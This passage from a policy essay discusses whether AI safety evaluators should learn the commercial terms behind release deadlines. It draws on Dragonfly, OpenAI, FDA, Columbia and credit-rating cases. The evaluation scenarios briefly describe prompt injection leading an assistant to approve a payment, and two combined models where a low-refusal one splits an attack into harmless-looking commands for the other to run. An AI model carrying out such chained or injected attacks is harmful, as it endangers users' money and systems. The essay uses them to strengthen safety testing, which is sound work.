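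The reviewers confronted the executives in charge about their discovery, and after a series of discussions Google told the engineers to stop using the data. The engineers switched to Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia, which were too different from searches made in China to make the product accurate. Google moved several groups of engineers to other work. Two sources said the dispute had effectively ended the project, and in December 2018 Pichai told Congress that Google had no plans "right now" to launch it.

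The reviewers may not deserve all the credit, because they found out when everyone else did. By then employees were protesting, senators were asking questions and human rights groups had condemned the plan. Sources also told The Intercept that the leaks and the outcry had forced executives to shelve it. The case supports the narrower conclusion that reviewers who learned of the data objected to its use and got it stopped.

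Google never publicly answered the detailed allegations in these articles. Keith Enright, its chief privacy officer, told a Senate hearing in September 2018 that the company would follow its privacy and security controls if it pursued business in China, according to Firstpost's *Google guards China search engine Project Dragonfly details from US Congress*. CBS News reported that he also said he was "not clear on the contours" of what the project included. Google may have told him very little, but a cautious witness could have said the same while knowing a lot.

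The engineers on Dragonfly, by contrast, knew a lot about the schedule. At a meeting in July 2018, Google outlined a launch between January and April 2019, or sooner. Managers said the main obstacle was the US trade war with China, which had slowed talks with the officials whose approval Google needed. So at least some staff knew the planned date and what was holding it up, while the privacy reviewers did not know about the 265.com data.

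### Information tenting at OpenAI

Frontier AI companies now divide information in a similar way, partly for good reasons such as preventing theft. OpenAI's version, known as information tenting, covers a project's code, data and conversations. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), summarising a Financial Times report based on unnamed people close to the company, gave the example of o1, a model OpenAI developed in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. Employees working on o1 could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

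One person told the Financial Times, "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," and said OpenAI later began giving more people access to the particular information they needed. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the company told the Financial Times it was investing heavily in security and privacy, and said the changes were not a response to any specific breach.

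The finer system is probably better for most staff, but it could create a new problem for evaluators. Under "everything or nothing", an evaluator with access to a project presumably learned about its intended customers along with its code. If OpenAI grants access piece by piece, somebody has to realise that the evaluator needs the customer's plans as well as the model.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, described the restrictions under his own name in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). He wrote that the company ran almost entirely on Slack, a workplace messaging service, with "a handful of slack workspaces with various permissions". Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* paraphrased this as "layered permissions", which suggests a more elaborate system than he described. French-Owen also wrote that OpenAI guarded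 its revenue and spending figures more closely, and that he regularly read news about the company in the press before it was announced internally.

An evaluator needs a list of planned integrations more than revenue figures, which mostly explain the pressure to release by a certain date. French-Owen did not say how OpenAI handled its partners' plans.

None of these accounts shows that tenting kept OpenAI's safety staff from any information. French-Owen wrote that a large number of people there worked on safety, and he did not describe them as lacking access. OpenAI may have told its evaluators about o1 from the beginning. The company could have used tenting to keep commercial plans from safety staff, but an auditor would have to ask the staff whether it ever did.

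### How compartmentalisation damages an assessment

The damage usually begins when evaluators make a wrong assumption about how the model will be used. Suppose that in the phone launch they receive the model and its specifications, but nobody mentions the payment tool, so they test the model as a chatbot. They find that a malicious message can persuade it to agree to a payment, and they rate the problem as minor because a chatbot cannot send money. The release reviewers approve the model based on that rating. The product team then connects it to the owner's bank account, where the same message could trigger a real payment.

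Every test result in that sequence is correct, but applies to a product the company isn't going to sell. The results lack what Samwald and colleagues call external validity, because they aren't a fair guide to behaviour outside the test environment. The reviewers who approved Dragonfly's code were in much the same position, since their approval might have been reasonable for a system that held no user data.

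Some risks appear only when two projects are combined. Suppose a web-hosting firm will let a model run commands on its customers' servers. The evaluators accept this because the model refuses to help with attacks. In another project, a security company will get a version that rarely refuses. A second group of evaluators accepts that because this version can only write text. A customer then buys both and connects them. The version that rarely refuses breaks an attack into harmless-looking commands, and the version on the servers runs them. An evaluator with access to both projects could have thought of this, but neither group had a reason to while working alone.

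This can happen even when everyone answers questions honestly. The Code lists interactions with other AI models and systems as a source of risk, but evaluators can examine an interaction only if they know the other system exists. At OpenAI, where the risk teams have separate leaders, one team might also know about an integration that matters to another team.

Everyone can then miss the gap. An evaluator who has never heard of the payment tool does not ask about it. The phone team knows about the tool but sees only that the model passed. An executive may know about the tool and receive the test results but never read how the evaluators set up the tests. Poulson's job at Google included improving searches in many languages, and The Intercept noted that Dragonfly could have used his work without his knowing. Staff could likewise review part of a project without knowing about the project.

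Writing assumptions down exposes some of these gaps. Under Measure 7.3, a company that follows the Code must explain, in its report on the model, the uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used and integrated. Evaluators could draft that part before testing starts, with sentences such as "We assume that the assistant cannot make payments." Someone who has read the phone maker's contract could then mark that as false without naming the phone maker. Evaluators won't write down an assumption they don't realise they are making, so giving them a fixed list of questions helps, starting with the first six rows of the table above.

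## Working out what a fixed date does to the testing

Evaluators need time as well as facts about use. In the EU's Code of Practice (Appendix 3.4, point 3), Samwald and colleagues ask companies to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt a test, debug it, run it and analyse the results. They say at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in one week in 2024, before the Code existed.

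The 20 days are an example, not a strict minimum. The right length depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is, so a company could defend a shorter period for a test that its staff have already run on several models. Teams can also do some of the design and debugging on an earlier version of the model, before training ends. A company can run several evaluations at once instead of spending 20 days on each in turn. An auditor who finds that a company tested for ten days should therefore ask what the team did in that time before deciding it was too short.

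Outside evaluators should get adequate time too, and finding them can take as long as the testing. Under Appendix 3.5, a company brings in independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or unless it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. A search of that length followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, but the invented phone launch has only seven weeks between the end of training on 1 April and the release on 20 May. The company would have had to publish its call by 25 March, a week before training ended. Staff who had heard only "some time this quarter" would not have known about that deadline.

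### Four tests and eight days

In another invented example, a company has four evaluations left and one team to run them. Running the evaluations in sequence would take 20 days, but the release is in 8.

| What the evaluation checks | Days |
|---|---|
| Whether the model gives useful help with biological weapons | 7 |
| Whether persistent users can talk it out of its safeguards | 5 |
| Whether text hidden in a document can make it obey a stranger | 4 |
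| Whether it does things nobody authorised when it uses tools | 4 |

The team can finish at most two evaluations, and only if it picks the two 4-day ones. The next shortest pair, the 5-day test and a 4-day test, takes nine days, so any other choice leaves time for just one.

A team that knows only the date will probably assume the model will be released to the public on day 8. The team could then reasonably run the biological weapons test, because it covers the worst potential harm, and report the other three tests as unfinished.

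Now suppose the team learns that the developer promised a single insurer access on day 8, and that 60 claims handlers there will use the model to read documents and update files. The model will stay on the developer's computers, and the developer will log what each handler asks. Nobody has promised the public anything for that day. The two 4-day tests match the insurer's use, so the team can run those first and recommend a release to the insurer on day 8. It can then spend 12 days on the other two tests, and the public launch can follow on day 20.

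A team at level 1 on the access scale can't propose this. It would also probably have spent its eight days on a test that matters much less for the insurer's 60 employees than for the public.

Whether the two short tests are enough for the insurer is a matter of judgement. A claims handler could still misuse the model, and the release review would have to accept that risk. The plan might also conflict with Measure 1.2 of the Code, under which a company completes its full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. Supplying even one business customer in the EU may count as placing it on the market. The company would need legal advice before relying on a staged release to save time.

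A product manager who knows the contract could come up with the plan instead of the evaluators, by reading the list of tests and asking whom each one protects. But someone has to see both the contract and the list, and at many companies that may not be anyone's job.

Even at level 1, the team could ask for more people and computing power. Running all four tests at once would take seven days, leaving a day to spare. Samwald and colleagues say a computing budget should allow for parallel runs. The team needs no commercial information to make this request, but it won't help if all four tests need the same two specialists.

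### What another 12 days are worth

Suppose instead that the company has promised the public launch for day 8, so a 12-day wait would cost it money. The team estimates that the remaining tests have a 5% chance of finding a flaw that the company could fix and that would otherwise cost it $200 million. Waiting therefore saves $10 million on average (5% of $200 million). After subtracting the cost of the delay, the company is on average $7 million better off if the delay costs $3 million, but $5 million worse off if it costs $15 million.

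An executive could say "the date is fixed" in either case, so an evaluator who hears only that can't tell which applies. The cost may also change sharply with the length of the delay. In the phone launch, a 12-day delay would fall within the two free weeks, but a 15-day delay might cost $30 million. Anyone asking what a delay would cost should therefore ask about delays of several lengths.

The calculation assumes that releasing on time would expose the company to the whole $200 million loss. But the company could keep testing after release. If it found the flaw on day 20 and withdrew the model, it might lose only a quarter of that, or $50 million. The expected saving from waiting would then be 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million, which doesn't justify even a $3 million delay. If customers run copies on their own machines and the company can't withdraw them, the expected saving goes back up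 to $10 million.

There is a good case for not telling evaluators what a delay would cost. They could report the 5% and the $200 million and leave the comparison to whoever makes the release decision. They could also express their estimate in dollars, such as "Another 12 days of testing are worth up to $10 million," without knowing the terms of any contract. Withholding the $15 million figure would also prevent it from influencing their estimate of the 5%. Experiments in other fields have found that background information can bias expert judgement.

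This works well for a simple choice between waiting and releasing, but it would not have produced the staged release, because a price doesn't show which customer is waiting for what. Evaluators who believe a date can't move may also never work out what moving it would be worth. And the $200 million includes commercial costs (refunds, lost sales and damages owed to partners) that evaluators can't estimate without help. If the company divides the work this way, it should record both the evaluators' price and the cost of delay, so a board member can later see whether anyone compared them.

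Pricing harm in money works reasonably well for refunds, repairs and outages, but badly when other people bear the loss. If a flaw would cost the company $200 million and the public $2 billion, the company's calculation leaves out most of the harm. Bankruptcy also limits what a company can lose, however many people its model hurts.

When people might die, whether a delay is worth its cost depends heavily on the dollar value placed on a life. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) roughly estimates that hurried drug reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. It values each life at $885,000, which it describes as a low-end figure, and so puts the loss at $1.2 billion to $8 billion. At ten times that value, the same deaths would amount to $12 billion to $80 billion, which could justify a delay that had seemed too expensive.

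Expected losses are hard to estimate when the harm would be enormous but the chance of it is very small. If evaluators can't tell whether the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is one in 10,000 or one in a million, the expected loss could be $100 million or $1 million. Under the Code, the most serious risks must meet criteria that the company set beforehand, and avoiding a $15 million delay doesn't justify releasing a model that fails them. Companies should therefore weigh expected losses against the cost of delay only for flaws that would be expensive but tolerable.

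### Drug approvals near a deadline

Both examples depend on the assumption that a deadline can make a safety decision worse. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for AI models, but researchers have tried to measure it for medicines, where deadlines are public and regulators have approved hundreds of products.

In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began charging drug companies fees in exchange for quicker reviews. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. The fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent reviewing new drugs that year.

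Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor, and his co-authors Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with the other drugs it approved. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label. In March 2008, they reported such problems for 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 3% of the others.

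The FDA said the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted that he and his colleagues had left out four or five warnings, but he said the FDA's own records were missing "a whole bunch". He published his raw data and a 151-page memo. His corrected figures covered approvals from 1993 to 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. When the Journal reported this in July, an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not yet had a chance to review the new analysis.

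The corrections reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs near a deadline and about 11 others, so a handful of missed warnings can change the result a great deal.

FDA staff later did their own study and found no such link. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, examined 219 drugs that companies had submitted from November 1997 onwards and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. The researchers looked at how close to its goal date the FDA approved each drug, as Mezher (2017) explained in *FDA Officials*, and found that the timing of the review did not predict either outcome.

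Drugs with a six-month priority review were about three and a half times as likely to receive a later warning as drugs with the usual ten-month review. The difference may come from the drugs themselves, because priority drugs often treat more serious conditions, for which doctors accept greater risks.

It is hard to choose between the two studies. The FDA staff had access to an internal database, but they were judging their own agency's deadlines, and one of them, the economist Clark Nardinelli, had taken part in the 2008 dispute. Their study left out the first years of the deadline system, when reviewers may have found it hardest to adjust. It also included at most 41 drugs with problems, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Carpenter's figures, meanwhile, can't show that the deadline itself caused the harm, because a drug still under review just before its deadline may have been a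 difficult case from the start.

Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern around dates not set by any rule. In data from the US, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, nearly 19% of approvals came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the US and before Lunar New Year in Asian countries, but neither rose before the other's holiday. This suggests that regulators were finishing pending reviews before a break. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening reactions and death, even after the researchers adjusted for the year and the type of disease.

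The researchers checked whether regulators saved their hardest cases for December or companies timed their applications to arrive then, and found no sign of either. The main weakness is the reports of harm, which are incomplete and tend to be more common for popular drugs. The researchers also accepted that faster approval might do more good than harm if regulators are usually too cautious.

For an AI safety lead, the most important point in these studies may be how much the FDA's reviewers knew. Both the deadlines and the arrangement behind them were public, so the reviewers were probably close to level 3 on the access scale. If Carpenter is right, deadlines weakened decisions by people who knew why they were in a hurry, so more access would not, on its own, protect an AI evaluator from the same pressure. The December pattern is a reason for companies to tell staff when a date can move,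 because people may otherwise hurry for a date that nobody would mind missing.

A short review may hurt AI evaluation more than it hurts FDA drug review. FDA reviewers study trials that a drug company has already finished, but AI evaluators produce much of the evidence themselves, so cutting a week from their schedule can leave them with less evidence as well as less time to think about it. However, an AI company can often correct or withdraw a model on its own servers within days, while a drug's side effects may take years to appear.

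An auditor can't repeat the drug studies inside one AI company, because there are too few launches. At Carpenter's corrected rates, a company that released 12 models would expect about two severe problems if its deadlines were tight and fewer than one if they weren't, and either result could easily occur by chance. The auditor would learn more from examining each launch separately.

One remedy that Cohen and colleagues suggest is for regulators to put some drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" and review them again before giving final approval. An AI company could easily copy this by repeating any rushed tests before it extends access to a model from one partner to the public.

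### The space station date and the Columbia accident

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during the launch in January and damaged the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) covered NASA's management as well as the physical cause. NASA had wanted to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by a particular date. The Board called this an "artificial requirement" that had created intense schedule pressure.

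The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the Node 2 schedule appeared to have influenced how managers responded to a warning. In October 2002 foam came off the tank of another shuttle, Atlantis, and gouged the insulation on one of its booster rockets. For the first time after a major debris event, managers did not classify the foam loss as a formal anomaly. They asked for an engineering analysis, but it was not due until after the next launch. If that launch had slipped past early December, the space station's crew would have exceeded its 180-day limit in orbit and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date.

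At a review before that next launch, NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% probability that foam would not come off the same area again. Investigators later found serious errors in the calculation. It left out three known losses from earlier flights and did not account for flights without usable pictures of the area. It also gave equal weight to the right side of the tank, where nobody had ever seen a loss. The investigators estimated that foam had come off on about 10% of missions.

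An error of that size would reverse the answer in the earlier calculation. With a 1% chance of finding the $200 million flaw, 12 more days of testing are worth $2 million, which is less than the $3 million delay would cost. With a 10% chance, they are worth $20 million, which justifies even the $15 million delay. Knowing the exact cost of a delay doesn't help much if the risk estimate is off by a factor of ten, and in this case safety staff had produced that estimate.

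The reviewers agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" and cleared the flight. The documents for Columbia's own review contain no discussion of the earlier foam loss, although the analysis of it was still unfinished. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought managers should have discussed it and might then have taken the damage to Columbia more seriously.

This evidence comes from a single accident, and the investigators knew how it had ended. The executive summary, which Spaceflight Now published, lists schedule pressure as one of several causes, alongside years of tight resources, changing priorities and a habit of relying on past success. The closest parallel with AI is that NASA's managers had set a target they could have moved. The parallel is weaker after launch, because a company can usually withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody could bring the shuttle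 back without putting it through re-entry.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called deadlines "an important management tool" but recommended that NASA evaluate them regularly, so that managers would recognise and understand any extra risk they took to meet a date and decide whether it was acceptable. At an AI company, this would mean listing the tests that staff had shortened or dropped because of the release date and naming the person who accepted the resulting risk.

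The investigators also proposed an independent Technical Engineering Authority. It would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

The proposal seems intended to stop the authority from having to answer for a late flight. That doesn't require keeping safety staff away from all commercial information. A body that verifies whether a shuttle is ready for a launch has to know when the launch is, and a person can know about a deadline without being responsible for meeting it. Still, "no connection" is a broad phrase, and it fits evaluators who report a risk and let someone else weigh the cost of delay better than it fits a safety lead who helps to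 set the date (level 4 on the access scale).

The proposed authority would also have had much more power than most AI safety staff appear to have. It could have refused a waiver regardless of the schedule, so it would have had little need to know what a delay would cost. Advisers such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have more use for the commercial facts, because they have to persuade someone who already knows them.

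## Telling safety staff the reasons without leaks or bias

A company may have good reasons to keep the terms of a deal from its safety staff. The terms could leak, the contract or the law could restrict who can be told, and people who know what a delay would cost might skew their findings. Most of these reasons justify limiting who is told and when, but few justify telling no one on the safety staff.

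### Theft and leaks

Some AI companies have tightened security to protect valuable secrets. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model, allegedly trained on data from ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI then sped up its security measures, which came to include fingerprint scans at sensitive labs, computers cut off from outside networks, and internal systems that block internet connections by default.

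Such measures mainly protect a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the methods behind them. Knowing that a handset goes on sale on 20 May doesn't let anyone run the model, as stealing the weights would. A rule that restricts access to weights therefore doesn't by itself justify hiding a contract date.

The date needs some protection for a different reason. A rival that knew it could launch the day before, and the phone maker could lose the surprise it was counting on. Suppose each person who knows the date has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If 60 people in sales, law and engineering already know, the chance of at least one leak is 26%. Telling three safety staff raises it to 27%, while telling 40 evaluators raises it to 39%. The risk of a leak is therefore a good reason to limit how many safety staff are told, but a weak reason to exclude them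 all.

Evaluators also handle more dangerous material than a release date, such as versions of a model that rarely refuse requests. A company that trusts them with such models would have to explain why it can't trust them with a contract. It might point to a breach, as OpenAI did when it fired three safety researchers in 2026, though the researchers dispute the company's account. Even then, it could tell some of its safety staff the terms and keep a record of who had read them.

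### Contracts, share prices and rivals

A partner's contract may forbid the company from revealing the terms or even the partner's name. But confidentiality clauses commonly let a company inform employees who need the information to carry out the agreement, and a lawyer could argue that this includes safety staff, because testing the model is part of delivering it. Whether that argument holds depends on the wording, so an auditor who is told that a contract prevented disclosure should ask to see the clause.

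The company can avoid the problem by naming safety staff as permitted recipients before it signs. In the phone launch, one sentence in February would have been enough. If an existing contract excludes them, the company can ask the partner for consent. The EU's Code of Practice preserves commercial confidentiality where EU law requires it, but Samwald and colleagues also expect that companies may agree with licensees and other businesses to share information about risk while protecting sensitive details.

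Securities law matters more once a company's shares trade publicly, because news of a delayed model could move the price. OpenAI was reportedly heading for a share listing in 2026. But the issue can arise before a listing, since the phone maker's shares may already be trading. In the US, an employee who buys those shares after learning of the deal at work may be breaking insider trading law.

Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule in force since 2000, bars public companies from disclosing non-public information selectively. It targets tips to investors and analysts, and doesn't normally stop a company from informing employees who have a duty to keep the information confidential. The rule explicitly exempted credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 removed the exemption. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision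 to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017), the agencies argued that the removal would make little difference to their long-standing practice of obtaining such information.

Rule 17g-4, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), requires the agencies to have written policies to prevent their staff from trading on the information they receive or spreading it improperly inside or outside the agency. An AI company could likewise list everyone who knows a sensitive date and bar them from trading. An evaluator paid partly in shares might then be unable to sell them for months, so some evaluators may reasonably prefer not to know the date.

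Competition law matters when a partner is also a rival, such as a cloud company that sells access to the developer's model while building its own. If the two exchange launch dates or prices, regulators may suspect them of coordinating. The law mainly restricts what the companies tell each other, and the developer can generally discuss its own launch with its own evaluators.

The partner's secrets need more care. If the cloud company has revealed when its own model will come out, the developer should keep that date from anyone planning a competing product. Telling safety staff is less risky than telling most other employees, since safety staff usually don't set prices or plan products. The main exceptions are evaluators who compare methods with colleagues at rival companies and outside assessors who work for several developers. Either could reveal a launch date to a competitor in an ordinary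 conversation about testing.

### How context affects expert judgement

Bias is a harder problem, because it can affect staff who would never leak anything. An evaluator who knows that a delay could cost $30 million may unintentionally read an ambiguous result as a pass. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI evaluators, so the best evidence comes from forensic science.

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. For each one, the researchers found a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed all five matches.

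About five years later, a colleague asked each examiner to look at the old pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched while investigating the Madrid train bombing. The examiners had agreed to be tested covertly at some point within 12 months, and they took this for ordinary work. They had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One examiner again found a match, three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

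Five people is a very small sample, and nobody re-examined old prints without the misleading story for comparison. Examiners sometimes contradict themselves anyway, and Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which those who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions about 10% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least four out of five changing their minds is roughly one in 2,000, so ordinary inconsistency is an unlikely explanation unless these prints were unusually difficult.

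Other context may have a smaller effect. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own past judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. That is much closer to the 10%. In earlier experiments with students, Dror and colleagues also found that emotional context mattered only when the prints were unclear.

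A penalty clause implies only which answer the company would prefer, so an experiment on loyalty is a closer comparison than the Madrid story, which implied the answer itself. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The researchers assigned the sides at random, according to a 2014 conference abstract from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS).

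The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* explains that the experts had attended a two-day training workshop in return for agreeing to do the paid work. Each then spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent one side. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that in all three main cases, the prosecution's experts scored the offender about three points higher on average on the PCL-R, a 40-point checklist for psychopathy.

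The largest effect in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Because the experts were randomly assigned to sides, the effect can't be due to lawyers hiring experts who already leaned their way, which is hard to rule out in studies of real cases.

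This is good evidence that a small amount of context can change expert scores, but it gives only limited support for hiding a contract. The experts in the study were reacting to who had hired them, which AI safety staff always know. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* points out that working for one side can also create a sense of belonging to its team. Many safety staff probably own shares in their company too. Withholding the $30 million penalty would not remove any of these pressures. An evaluator who learned of the penalty and disliked the deal might exaggerate a risk to stop it, but neither experiment tested for this reaction.

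Fixed scoring rules may help more. Loyalty affected the experts' scores less on the Static-99R, a scale for predicting whether sex offenders will reoffend, than on the PCL-R. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* notes that the Static-99R is more structured and requires less subjective judgement.

An evaluator can't easily bias the result of an automated test with a preset pass mark, like those OpenAI uses. Judging whether a human attacker succeeded through skill or luck leaves more room for bias, so a company that wants to keep commercial facts out of part of the assessment should start with such judgements.

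### What credit-rating analysts may know

The law requires credit-rating agencies to deal with this kind of bias. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating and can switch to another agency if it dislikes the rating. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the agencies, found that sales staff at the three largest had discussed effects on business with the people who set ratings, according to Courthouse News' *SEC Wants Chinese Wall at Credit Rating Agencies*.

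Rule 17g-5, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), bars a credit rating agency from issuing a rating if anyone who helps to determine ratings, or to develop or approve the methods, also negotiated, discussed or arranged the fee. It also bars a rating if such a person takes part in sales or marketing, or "is influenced by sales or marketing considerations". The SEC adopted the fee ban in 2009 and the sales and marketing ban in 2014. It can exempt an agency from the sales and marketing ban if the agency is too small to keep that work separate from ratings, and a small AI company might have the same problem.

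Analysts can still know whether the issuer paid for a rating, because the agency has to disclose this with each one, and they also use confidential information about the borrower. The rule keeps them away from their own agency's commercial interests, much as the Columbia investigators wanted a technical authority with no responsibility for the schedule. An AI company could follow this model by telling evaluators the release date and the partner's plans for the system, while keeping them out of negotiations over price and penalties.

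This separation can fail when time is short. In July 2017 a bond issuer hired S&P Global Ratings to rate bonds backed by large mortgages, S&P's first job of that type in more than two years. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022), S&P's analysts initially said that the safest bonds qualified for the top AAA rating. On 4 August they found that this was a mistake, because S&P's criteria required a 0.75% cushion against losses and the bonds had 0.65%. By then the issuer had sold 92% of the offering, and it threatened to drop S&P.

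S&P's compliance staff had to check certain emails between the sales and rating teams and remove commercial arguments. One official passed on the issuer's deadline, which was the next day, but deleted a sentence saying the matter had "major ramifications" for S&P's business. An AI company might want roughly the same thing, where safety staff learn the date but not the commercial stakes. But a different compliance official then sent the analysts the whole email. The same thing happened with another message on 9 August.

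The analysts worked late on 8 August and concluded that a feature of the bonds could supply the missing 0.10%. They relied partly on their own research into whether a downturn was likely within 15 years, although S&P's official economic outlook covered only three to five years. The rating committee voted unanimously for AAA shortly before the issuer set the price.

Under the rule, an attempt to influence a rating is a breach whether or not it succeeds. The SEC also found that the checking policy was not reasonably designed for so many urgent messages in so short a time. S&P, which had reported the matter itself, paid $2.5 million without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2022). An AI company that relied on someone to filter messages could face the same problem in the last week before a launch.

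Researchers disagree about whether ratings have improved, and none of the main studies isolates the effect of separating analysts from sales. They examine the Dodd-Frank Act as a whole:

- Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that agencies gave lower ratings to corporate bonds and issued more false warnings after the Act, with no gain in accuracy.
- Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, found that ratings became more informative, except for highly complex assets.
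- *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on …* (2018), which covers state government bonds from 2004 to 2014, found higher ratings and no evidence that S&P's had become less accurate.

The Act also changed the agencies' legal liability, among other things. The fee ban came before the Act, and the SEC adopted the sales and marketing ban only in 2014, the last year of the state bond data. An AI company could still adopt similar rules as a precaution, but they aren't a proven remedy. The result for complex assets is particularly discouraging, since judging a new AI model is probably more like rating a complicated security than a simple bond.

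### Four ways to share the terms

A company can limit who learns the terms, what they learn or when they learn it. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Choice | What it protects | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named safety lead is read in | The full terms, because only one more person knows them | The lead has to request changes without explaining them | The lead is absent, or accepts the date when others would have objected |
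| Lawyers write a summary without the partner's name | The partner's identity | Lawyers' time, including updates when the terms change | The summary omits something important, or readers guess the partner |
| A small cleared group reads the terms | The full terms, with a record of who has seen them | Paperwork and possible limits on trading shares | The group keeps growing, or nobody in it understands the tests |
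| Evaluators learn the reason after recording their judgement | The independence of the risk judgement | Extra steps and careful records | The reason arrives too late to affect the tests, or rumours arrive first |

Telling one lead the reason for a release date suits a deal that the company must keep very quiet. In the phone launch, the lead could tell the evaluators to plan for two more weeks of testing without saying why. The company should also tell a deputy, so that someone can take over if the lead is ill and the lead has someone to consult.

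A written summary can reach more people. For the phone launch, it might read: "A partner expects the model on 20 May. It will accept the older model for two weeks at no charge, after which a delay could cost us $30 million. The assistant will make payments for about 40 million people." This gives staff nearly everything at level 3 on the access scale except the partner's identity. But anyone who follows the industry might recognise the phone maker from the figure of 40 million, so the lawyers might prefer "tens of millions". Someone who understands the tests should compare the summary with the contract, because a lawyer may not realise that a particular tool matters.

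Competitors that plan to merge already use this kind of cleared group. They must keep competing until the deal closes, so a "clean team" of lawyers and selected staff reads sensitive prices and customer lists and passes on only its conclusions. An AI company could form a similar group from the safety lead, a lawyer and one evaluator from each risk team. It would work well when the partner is a rival or the information could move a share price, because those cases already call for a record of who has the information.

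### Disclosure in sequence

Forensic scientists developed disclosure in sequence, which they call sequential unmasking, to prevent the kind of bias that Dror and colleagues found. A DNA analyst interprets the crime scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile. If the analyst later changes the interpretation, a court can see the change in the record and ask about it.

In the phone launch, it could work like this:

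1. Before testing, the safety lead gives the evaluators every fact about use that could change the risk, including the payment tool, the number of owners and whether the company can withdraw the model.
2. The evaluators run the tests. They record their risk rating, how confident they are, and which further tests they want and how long those would take. They date the record, and nobody may edit it.
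3. The lead reveals the commercial reason for the date, including the phone maker's terms.
4. The evaluators may revise their rating or their plan. They log the old version, the new one, the reason for the change and who suggested it.
5. Someone who took no part in the assessment reads the log before the release review.

"We tested an outdated version of the payment tool" is a good reason to change a rating. "The partner can't wait" may be a reason to change the order of the tests, but it isn't evidence about the risk. If the log entry is "further discussion", the reader in step 5 should ask what was discussed.

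The first step matters more here than in a DNA laboratory. An analyst can interpret a DNA sample without knowing what the suspect told the police, but evaluators who first heard of the payment tool in step 3 would have to repeat their tests. Their rating might then change for a good reason, but the change would look like bias in the log. Someone on the safety side should therefore decide which facts evaluators receive in the first step.

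Waiting until step 3 also has a drawback, because the team may need the delivery terms to choose its tests. The team with four tests and eight days could propose a staged release only because it knew the terms before making that choice. A company can avoid this problem by combining two of the choices in the table. The lead learns the terms at the start and decides the order of the tests, while the evaluators learn them only after recording their ratings. The lead may still be biased, so the evaluators should set the ratings themselves, and the log should show any attempt by the lead to change them.

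The method also depends on evaluators not hearing the reason early. If the company has already announced the handset, or invited staff to a launch party as OpenAI did before it tested GPT-4o, the evaluators know roughly why the date matters. They should add what they have heard to the record in step 2, so that nobody later treats their rating as blind.

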